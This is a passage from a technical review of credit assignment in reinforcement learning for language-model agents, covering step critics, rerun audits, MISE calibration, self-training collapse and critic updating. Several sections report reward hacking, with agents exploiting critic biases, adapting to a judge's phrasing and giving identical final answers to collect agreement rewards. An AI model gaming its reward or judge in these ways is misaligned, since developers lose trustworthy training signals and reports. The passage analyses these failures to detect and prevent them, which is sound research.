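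The labels also follow a rule that may not suit credit assignment. After a mistake, every step that depends on it counts as wrong until the agent corrects it or moves on to something unrelated. If an agent picks up a tomato instead of an egg and then heats the tomato, both steps count as wrong, although the first caused the problem. A critic could therefore match these labels well and still assign blame poorly across the steps.

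In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) labelled 170 failed runs and asked GPT-5 to find the exact step of the decisive error, which they define as the first error from which the agent doesn't recover. In a second version, GPT-5 also received a list of rules that the agent appeared to have broken. Another part of the system had generated this list from the tool descriptions, any written policy and the run itself.

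| Failed runs | Median steps | GPT-5 alone | GPT-5 with broken rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-service incidents | 3 | 80.2% | 81.7% |
| Mixed tasks from earlier datasets | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |
| Web and file tasks | 33 | 32.6% | 34.1% |
| Retail customer service | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |

GPT-5 did much worse on the longer runs. It is no longer a leading model, but the newer models that Rahman and colleagues tested also found the first mistake in less than a third of long runs.

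The list of broken rules helped most in retail, where the agent had a written policy to follow. It could also mislead GPT-5. In one run, the agent treated a PDF as downloaded when it wasn't, and this error ruined everything that followed. The system's evidence pointed instead to step 51, where a safety filter had in fact blocked the agent, but long after the decisive mistake.

Three people independently labelled 30 of the runs, with an average kappa of 0.89. Barke and colleagues discuss this figure mainly as evidence that their failure categories are clear, so agreement on the exact step may be lower. Labelling took 20 to 24 minutes per run, so one person would need roughly a week to audit 100 failed runs.

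Another useful test is to compare a critic with the simple rule of always naming the last step as the decisive one. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites work by Naagarajan and Streif showing that this rule is right 67% to 96% of the time on existing tests of failure diagnosis. The rule fell to near chance only on failures whose decisive step could be confirmed by rerunning the task.

### Restarting from the disputed step

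People can agree that a step looks wrong without knowing whether it reduced the agent's chance of success. To test this directly, a developer restores the environment to the moment before the step. The agent then continues several times after the original action and several times after an alternative, and the developer compares the success rates. With n reruns of each action, the standard error of the difference is

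√[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. With 16 reruns of each action, the standard error can reach 0.18, which happens when both rates are 50%. Suppose the agent in the egg task succeeds 45% of the time after walking to the microwave and 10% after using the fridge. The difference is 0.35 and the standard error about 0.15, so 16 reruns would usually reveal the mistake. They would reveal little about a step that changed the success rate by 5 points. Reducing the standard error to 0.025 could take 800 reruns of each action.

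The original action needs to be rerun too, because the agent might succeed on a second try anyway. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step with several alternatives, reruns everything that follows, and counts the step as responsible for the failure if any alternative leads to success. If an agent succeeds 20% of the time whatever it does at that step, at least one of five alternatives will succeed about 67% of the time, so the method would often misidentify a harmless step as the cause. *ReplayRCA* avoids this by rerunning the original action as a placebo.

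The choice of alternative action affects what the test measures. Using the critic's proposed correction tests whether that correction helps. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead draws a new action from the agent's own policy, which compares the original step with what the agent would normally do. This comparison is closer to the advantage, Q − V, that training needs.

A developer could audit a critic without getting a firm answer about each step. They could take 400 steps that the critic flagged and rerun each one once with the original action and once with an alternative. If about half the reruns succeed, the average difference in success rate between the two actions has a standard error of about 0.035. Doing the same for steps that the critic approved would show whether its flags pick out the steps that reduce success. For a fixed number of reruns, testing many steps once is better than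 testing a few repeatedly, because it covers more of the critic's judgements.

### Letting reruns set the credit

PROVER, which Jung and colleagues published in September 2026, builds this kind of test into training. A language model chooses which steps to examine, and reruns determine how much extra credit they get. PROVER uses only groups in which one, two or three of the eight attempts succeed:

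- A judge reads the shortest successful attempt and looks for a problem that several failed attempts share. It then picks up to four consecutive steps that solved or avoided this problem.
- PROVER restores the situation just before those steps and the situation just after them. The current policy makes eight fresh attempts from each.
- If the success rate is higher after the steps, PROVER adds the difference to their advantage. Otherwise, they keep their ordinary GRPO advantage.

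Suppose two of eight attempts at the egg task succeed. Jung and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, so every step of a successful attempt starts with an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The judge picks the step that took the egg. Two of the eight fresh attempts started before this step succeed, as do three of the eight started after it. PROVER adds the difference in success rate, 0.125, which raises the step's advantage to 0.875.

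With only eight reruns from each point, the standard error of the difference can reach 0.25, which is larger than most real effects. Many of these errors would average out over training, but PROVER keeps the positive differences and discards the negative ones. A step that makes no difference therefore still gains credit on average, about 0.10 if the agent succeeds half the time. A judge that kept choosing useless inventory checks would slightly reinforce them. Jung and colleagues acknowledge this bias. Including the negative differences would remove it for whichever steps the judge picks.

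The table gives results for Qwen3.5-4B, in percent.

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop | Search questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 93.8 | 45.7 | 40.9 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with extra attempts | 93.3 | 44.9 | 41.2 | 59.8 |
| PROVER with randomly chosen steps | 94.0 | 42.4 | 42.8 | 59.7 |
| PROVER, judge Qwen3.5-9B | 98.5 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 62.8 |
| PROVER, judge GPT-5.4-mini | 98.3 | 47.9 | 47.0 | 64.4 |
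| PROVER, judge GPT-5.4 | 96.3 | 47.2 | 43.8 | 62.4 |

Giving GRPO as many extra attempts as PROVER used for reruns didn't help. Reruns at random steps didn't help either, so the judge's choice of step matters. On search questions, the reruns supported 62.5% of GPT-5.4-mini's choices and 19.5% of the random ones. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, PROVER also scored about two points higher on average than CriticSearch, which turns the model's judgements directly into credit.

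GPT-5.4 did worse than its smaller version, which suggests that differences of about two points between judges could be chance. The paper reports the spread across repeated tests, but not across repeated training runs. None of the judges was the policy itself. The closest was Qwen3.5-9B, a larger model from the same family, so we don't know whether a 4B model could choose useful steps from its own attempts.

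Reruns added little computation because PROVER checks only one short segment in each eligible group. The policy generated 2.4% more text per update on ALFWorld and 16.8% more on search questions, where the time per update rose from 1.4 to 2.3 minutes. The method rewards good steps in successful attempts but doesn't identify mistakes in failed ones, and it can't help when every attempt fails.

### Which environments allow restarts

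A restart has to restore both the agent's conversation and the environment. Jung and colleagues did this in ALFWorld, WebShop and a search environment with a fixed copy of Wikipedia. BrowseComp-Plus should also work, because its documents never change. For software tasks, a developer can usually save a snapshot of the files and running programs. Simulated customers are harder to reproduce, because the language model playing the customer may answer differently each time. This adds noise, but the comparison is still fair if both actions start from the same conversation and database.

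Some simulators contain random events or information that the agent can't see, which can make a situation hard to restore exactly. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines this problem in AppWorld, the set of simulated consumer apps, to determine which restored situations are faithful enough for later tests. A basic check is to repeat the recorded actions and see whether the same observations come back. Even if they do, the restoration may not be exact, because something the agent hasn't looked at yet may have changed.

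Live websites can change between reruns, and an agent can't take back a real email or payment. So developers of agents that work in these settings have to run these tests in a simulated copy of the environment or rely on human labels.

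## Keeping training from amplifying a biased critique

Even a critic that passes an audit makes some mistakes, and the agent is trained on all of them. The harm depends on whether the mistakes are random or favour one kind of action.

### Random mistakes weaken the signal

Suppose a critic labels each step +1 for good or −1 for bad, and is right with probability q whatever the step. The average label for a good step is then

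q × (+1) + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

and for a bad step it is −(2q − 1). A critic that is right 70% of the time gives good steps +0.4 on average and bad steps −0.4, so training still moves in the right direction. At 50% accuracy both averages are zero, and below 50% their signs reverse.

Every label still has size 1, so the noise in the update stays about the same while the useful signal shrinks. If a fraction q of the labels are correct, matching the precision of perfect labels takes roughly 1 / (2q − 1)² times as much data, which is 1.6 times as much at 90% accuracy, 6 times at 70% and 25 times at 60%.

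Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, prove a matching result for GRPO-style training on final answers. If each 0-or-1 reward is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the average update keeps its direction and shrinks to 1 − 2ε of its size. They also measured the cosine between the updates from corrupted and correct rewards, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base on maths problems. The cosine is 1 if the two updates point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if they point in opposite directions. With 20% of the rewards flipped at random, they estimated it at 1.01, which is 1 within the margin of error.

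### Mistakes that favour one action

Wilson and colleagues then corrupted the same share of rewards by a rule, marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect answers right. The cosine fell to 0.29 with 20% of the rewards wrong and to −0.13 with 31% wrong, which means the update pointed slightly away from the correct one. These measurements cover single updates on maths answers, not agent steps. But a critic that overrates inventory checks makes the same kind of mistake, because its errors all push the agent in the same direction.

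If praise is labelled +1 and criticism −1, a useless inventory check that the critic praises 81% of the time has an average label of 0.81 − 0.19 = +0.62. Suppose these checks make up a tenth of all steps and the critic judges the remaining steps correctly 75% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 19%, or about 69%, which looks safely above one half. Yet a useful step has an average label of only 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.50, so training on these labels rewards checking the inventory more than making progress.

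The outcome reward does little to correct this at first, because a single check hardly changes the chance of success. The penalty becomes noticeable only once the agent makes many checks.

### How MISE calibrates its critic

The 81% figure comes from Yao and colleagues, who published Mutual Information Self-Evaluation (MISE), a method for limiting this problem, in April 2026. In their main test environment, the agent has 20 steps to explore a simulated house, find a cookbook and prepare a meal. The game gives points for a few subgoals, such as chopping a tomato with a knife, but none for most other useful actions.

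After each attempt, the same model reads the whole record and labels every action good (+1) or bad (−1). Training rewards the action with the average of this label and a score based on the points the agent earned from that step onwards. It separately rewards the model's labelling with

r_C = 2 × clip(1.2 − 2 × |p_real − p_self|, 0, 1) − 1

where p_real is the share of the maximum game score that the attempt earned, p_self is the share of its actions that the model labelled good, and clip limits the result to between 0 and 1.

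Suppose an attempt earns 20% of the points. If the model praises 90% of the actions, the gap between the two shares is 0.7, the clipped term is 0 and r_C is −1. If the model praises 45%, the gap is 0.25, the clipped term is 0.7 and r_C is +0.4. Any gap of up to 0.1 earns the full +1.

The method's name comes from a theoretical argument by Yao and colleagues. They show that the distance between the agent and an imagined version of it that knows the future splits into two parts. Reducing one part, the mutual information between an action and what follows it, helps the agent act as if it had foresight. Reducing the other makes the agent copy the critic's average preferences, including its biases, which is why they add calibration. However, the argument has a gap that makes it better as a motivation for the method than as a proof. The distance they split is a KL divergence, which depends on the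 order of the two distributions being compared, and they link the reward to the divergence in the opposite order.

### What the MISE experiments found

With LLaMA3-8B, inventory checks rose from 8.51% of actions before training to 24.28% after training on uncalibrated self-evaluation, but only to 14.34% after training with calibration. Calibration prevented about 63% of the increase. Yao and colleagues call the 14.34% share "only slightly higher" than the original, but it is 1.7 times as high. They give no figure for training on the game score alone, so some of the increase may not come from the critic.

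They also replaced the self-evaluations with random labels and with deliberately false ones. To measure the critic's accuracy, they hand-labelled 764 actions from 44 attempts. The table gives percentages.

| Training | Critic accuracy | Task completion on unseen games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 17.2 |
| PPO on the game score alone | 68.1 | 24.5 |
| PPO with uncalibrated self-evaluation | 65.9 | 25.6 |
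| MISE | 72.3 | 28.9 |
| PPO with random labels | 64.2 | 19.0 |
| PPO with false labels | 57.9 | 0.2 |

Uncalibrated self-evaluation added only 1.1 points to plain PPO, although the critic agreed with the human labels about two thirds of the time. Calibration added another 3.3 points. Averaged over three environments, including ScienceWorld and WebShop, calibration added 3.1 points with LLaMA3-8B, 3.3 with Qwen2-7B and 1.8 with Gemma2-9B. MISE took about 48 hours to train on the cooking game, compared with 28 for PPO.

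Random labels did worse than no labels, as the calculation predicts. They average to zero, so they add noise but no information. After training with false labels, fewer than 3% of the agent's commands were valid. A critic can easily identify a nonsensical command as bad, so reversing its labels probably rewards nonsense more reliably than anything else.

The accuracy column calls for some caution because it includes only evaluations with a readable label. These made up 86% of evaluations for MISE, 68% without calibration and about 2% after training on false labels, so the 57.9% accuracy in the last case is based on very few evaluations. The 764 actions also come from only 44 attempts, and labels within an attempt are likely to be right or wrong together.

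Self-evaluation can also reduce a habit the agent learned from demonstrations. Yao and colleagues first trained LLaMA3-8B on demonstrations in which the player routinely tried to open doors that were already open. The trained agent did this 909 times on the test games, compared with 15 times for the original model. Further training with MISE reduced this to 665. The critic had good evidence in this case because the game reports that the door is already open.

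### Calibration matches the amount of praise

The calibration reward depends only on how many actions the model praises, not on which ones. Suppose an attempt has ten actions, five useful and five inventory checks, and earns half the points. Praising only the five useful actions gives p_self = 0.5 and r_C = +1, and so does praising only the five checks. Calibration can still reduce the overrating of checks indirectly, because attempts full of checks tend to score badly and the model then has to praise fewer actions in them. This may explain why the share of checks fell without returning to its original level.

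The share of points an attempt earns is also a poor target for the share of its steps that the critic rates as good. In the ALFWorld attempts that Cheng and colleagues analysed, about 65% of the steps in successful attempts made no progress. An accurate critic would praise only the other 35%. With p_real = 1, the gap would be 0.65 and r_C would be −1, the worst possible value. To earn the full reward, the critic would have to praise at least 90% of the steps, most of which made no progress. The cooking game awards partial scores and its attempts are shorter, so accuracy and reward may conflict less there. A developer who applies MISE to an all-or-nothing task should expect calibration to make the critic harsher about failures and more lenient about successes.

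Calibrating each type of action separately would deal with the inventory problem more directly. The developer could rerun a sample of inventory checks against alternative actions, as described earlier, and if the critic overrates checks on average, subtract that average from its scores for them. This needs enough samples of each action type, but far fewer than checking each step individually would.

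### When self-generated rewards replace the outcome

MISE keeps the game score in the reward. Several research teams have tested training without any such external score, mostly on maths problems. Their results also matter for agents that have an outcome reward, because when every attempt in a group fails, the self-scores in Self-Guide and StraTA are the main training signal left.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each problem 32 times and rewarded every answer that matched the most common one. At first this worked about as well as training on the correct answers. When the model was trained on DAPO, a set of 17,398 problems, its accuracy on separate test problems peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training on correct answers kept improving the model.

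As accuracy collapsed, the model's self-assigned reward and its distance from the original model both jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which earns the maximum reward because identical answers always agree. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-3B at step 846. The model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It did the same on a problem about a spinning wheel, and both answers received full reward.

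Majority voting strengthens whatever the model already prefers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) shows that a complete update would multiply the odds of the majority answer by a fixed factor. If that factor is 2 and the model gives a particular wrong answer 60% of the time, three complete updates would raise the probability of that answer to 75%, then 86%, then 92%. Real updates move the odds in the same direction, but by less. The paper also reports a related experiment that trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with the model's own confidence as the reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred, right or wrong.

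All five kinds of self-generated reward tested on Qwen3-1.7B-Base improved the model at first and then made it worse. Even with the most stable settings found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps. How it collapsed depended on the reward. Rewarding the total probability of an answer made answers very short, because each extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

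Code gave similar results. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained a 1.5B model on four measures of its own certainty. With one of them, the model reached 16.6% on a coding benchmark by step 30, slightly better than the 15.4% it reached at step 100 under GRPO with real tests. But none of the four runs kept improving, and by step 100 their average response had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, compared with about 5,300 under GRPO.

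These collapses seem to conflict with Wilson and colleagues' finding that updates from majority voting pointed in almost the same direction as updates from correct answers. The model's errors probably change during training, which would explain the difference. Early on, it gives different wrong answers to different problems, so the errors largely cancel. Once it starts giving every problem the same answer, which earns full reward, its errors all push the updates in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues' training runs lasted only 26 steps, too short to reach that stage. Even by step 20, the model's majority answer was right on 84.5% of test problems after training on correct answers, compared with 77.2% after training on votes.

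### Remedies for self-training collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. The simplest was to stop training when accuracy peaked, which they detected using correct answers for 1% of the DAPO problems. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so this small sample was enough. They also trained on fixed majority answers from the original model, which made training much more stable and gave similar accuracy. Finally, they trained on only the easiest third of the problems. This delayed the collapse and brought accuracy close to that of training with correct answers on the full set.

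*Co-rewarding* (2025) also uses the model's answers to rephrased versions of each question, so a shortcut tied to one wording earns less reward. The accuracy of the votes stayed stable, while it fell sharply with ordinary majority voting. In principle, a model that always answers 0 would still earn full reward, because rephrasing the question doesn't change its answer.

He et al. found that the size of the training set also affects stability. Over 600 steps, runs with 128 problems or fewer stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. With few problems, the model seems to settle on an answer to each one without changing much else. A small training set is therefore useful for adapting a model to a small, fixed set of tasks, but of little use for training an agent to handle thousands of different ones.

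For agents, keeping a real outcome in the reward is the more reliable remedy. If the critique only divides the outcome reward among the steps, the agent can't earn reward from agreement alone. If self-scores add to the reward, the developer can drop them for any group of attempts in which none succeeded, but the agent then learns nothing from that group.

### Freezing the critic

If the critic uses the agent's current weights, every update to the agent also changes the critic. *What Is Missing* (2026) calls this a moving judge and suggests it may give unstable feedback, because a change that makes the agent worse can also make its judgements worse. Using a frozen copy of the agent as the critic avoids this and makes experiments easier to interpret. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains chemistry models, freezes its judge partly so that any improvement must come from the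 model under training.

A frozen critic keeps its original biases, however. If it overrates inventory checks by the same amount throughout training, the agent can learn to exploit that error. *When Models Judge Themselves* (2026) limits this risk by basing the reward on agreement between answers and using a frozen copy of the starting model only to adjust it.

A frozen critic can also become outdated as the agent improves. An agent on the egg task may fail early in training because it never finds the microwave, and later because it forgets to close the door. Advice to look for the microwave is useless by then, and a critic that has learned only the early mistakes may miss the new one.

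Wilson and colleagues measured how much this can weaken an update. At step 20 of their majority-vote run, they labelled the same responses with the current model's majority answers and with the original model's. The two sets of labels were almost equally accurate, at 35% and 33%, but the current labels delivered 98% of the useful part of the update and the old ones only 63%. This is consistent with Shafayat and colleagues' success with fixed labels, because a weaker update in the right direction can still give better results over a long run if the alternative eventually collapses.

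### Updating the critic along with the agent

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, compared frozen and updated critics on agent tasks. In their method, ECHO, the agent attempts a task and receives a score from an external source. A critic reads the attempt and its score and writes eight separate critiques. The agent then tries again with each one. Training rewards the critic for the improvement:

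critic reward = ln[(1.1 − score before) / (1.1 − score after)]

An increase from 0.90 to 0.95 earns a reward of 0.29, while one from 0.10 to 0.15 earns only 0.05, so the critic is still rewarded for finding small flaws once the agent is doing well. The critic and the agent start from the same model but have separate weights, so this is close to self-critique but not quite the same.

The table gives scores out of 100. DeepSearch is a set of search questions.

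| Model | Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | ECHO, frozen critic | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | ECHO, updated critic | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 83.6 | 89.5 | 81.2 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ECHO, frozen critic | 85.0 | 92.5 | 72.2 | 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ECHO, updated critic | 90.0 | 93.8 | 85.6 | 46.8 |

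The updated critic did better in all eight comparisons. On ScienceWorld, training with a frozen critic was 9 to 11 points worse than training with no critic. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent relied too heavily on advice that no longer applied.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also diagnosed failed attempts from early, middle and late training, and the common causes of failure changed. But the frozen critic had never been trained to write critiques, so the updated critic's advantage in the table may come partly from learning to write useful ones, not only from keeping up with the agent's changing failures. Freezing a critic halfway through training would show how much of the advantage depends on keeping up. The WebShop results give some evidence that the frozen critic became outdated, since it did well early on and fell behind later.

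ECHO's critic also had an external score to learn from. Updating a critic on its own labels is riskier. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) found this with driving and robot-control systems. In the driving experiment, a critic decided whether each newly trained version should replace the old one, and a separate judge that wasn't used in training checked the decisions. After the first round, the gap between the critic and the judge was 0.095 when the critic was updated on its own labels and 0.045 when it was updated on true labels. The self-updated critic kept one new version in every run, and each was worse than its predecessor in a city it hadn't trained on. The separate judge rejected all 15 candidate versions.

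True labels roughly halved the gap. In the robot-control experiment, where training did produce real improvements, the critic inside the loop accepted one version that was worse and rejected three that were better. Updating the critic therefore doesn't remove the need for an independent test.

Updating a critic can also improve it. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the model it judges, and the judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, a separate test of reward models, rose from 92.6% to 94.0%. The gain was largest on the hardest comparisons, which matter most once the trained model rarely gives an obviously bad answer.

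Updating the critic in stages is a reasonable compromise. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) alternates between training the critic with the agent fixed and training the agent with the new critic. Before replacing the old critic, the developer can test both critics on recent attempts with known labels, which shouldn't come from either critic.

### What to log during training

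The total reward can hide a failing critic, so the outcome reward and the self-scores need separate logs. If the self-scores rise while success stays flat or falls, the agent is probably learning to raise its self-scores without getting better at the task. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent adapted to its judge's phrasing. The share of its reasoning that the judge approved rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision at finding defects didn't change. MISE without calibration showed a milder form of this problem. The model praised up to 60% of its actions while completing less of the task than the calibrated version.

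In groups with both successes and failures, developers can also log the average self-score of each. If successes used to score well above failures and the difference disappears, the critic's scores no longer distinguish them. This requires no extra data because training already produces the scores and outcomes. Developers should measure the success rate on held-out tasks. With 128 tasks, its standard error can reach 4.4 percentage points, so a trend over several tests is stronger evidence than a single drop.

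When the self-scores and the success rate diverge, the developer can return to the last good checkpoint and resume training from it twice, once with the critique and once without. If only the run with the critique gets worse, the critique is the likely cause.

A critic's bias can show up as a growing share of one action type before the success rate noticeably falls. Two hundred attempts of 20 steps contain 4,000 actions. If 8.5% of them are inventory checks, the standard error of that share is about 0.4 points, or somewhat more because actions within an attempt are related. The success rate over the same 200 attempts has a standard error of up to 3.5 points. A rise in inventory checks from 8.5% to 12% would therefore be easy to detect, but the small loss of success it causes would be hard to detect. Some growth is healthy, since an agent that learns to cook will use the microwave more. Growth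 is a warning sign when the critic praises the action but the action is no more common in successful attempts than in failed ones.

The critic's approval rate is harder to interpret because it should rise as the agent improves. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a study of training for virtual clothes fitting, the judge initially failed 11% of the items on its checklists. The failure rate fell to 3% when the reward peaked, then rose to 19% by the end of training as the reward collapsed. A low failure rate could mean that the work is good or that the judge no longer detects faults. Inserting known faults into a few recent attempts can show which is happening. If the critic approves those attempts too, its approval is weak evidence that the work is good.

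When the critic approves almost everything, GRPO also has few or no reward differences to learn from. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures this by the share of pairs within a group that have equal rewards and the share of groups in which every reward is equal. If six of eight failed attempts in a group get the same self-score and the other two share a lower one, 16 of the 28 pairs are tied. When both measures approach 100% on the self-scores, the critic is no longer contributing to training, and the developer can drop it to save computation.

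Attempt length should also be logged separately. Longer attempts without better results suggest that the agent is earning credit for extra steps, or that nothing discourages it from continuing, as when Self-Credit's 8B model searched excessively without the penalty for repeated failures. A sharp fall in length can be just as serious, as the coding experiments showed. Successes and failures should have separate averages, because an agent that starts to succeed on long tasks has good reason to take more steps. If failed attempts keep getting longer while successful ones don't, reading a dozen of the failures will usually show whether the agent is exploring or repeating itself.
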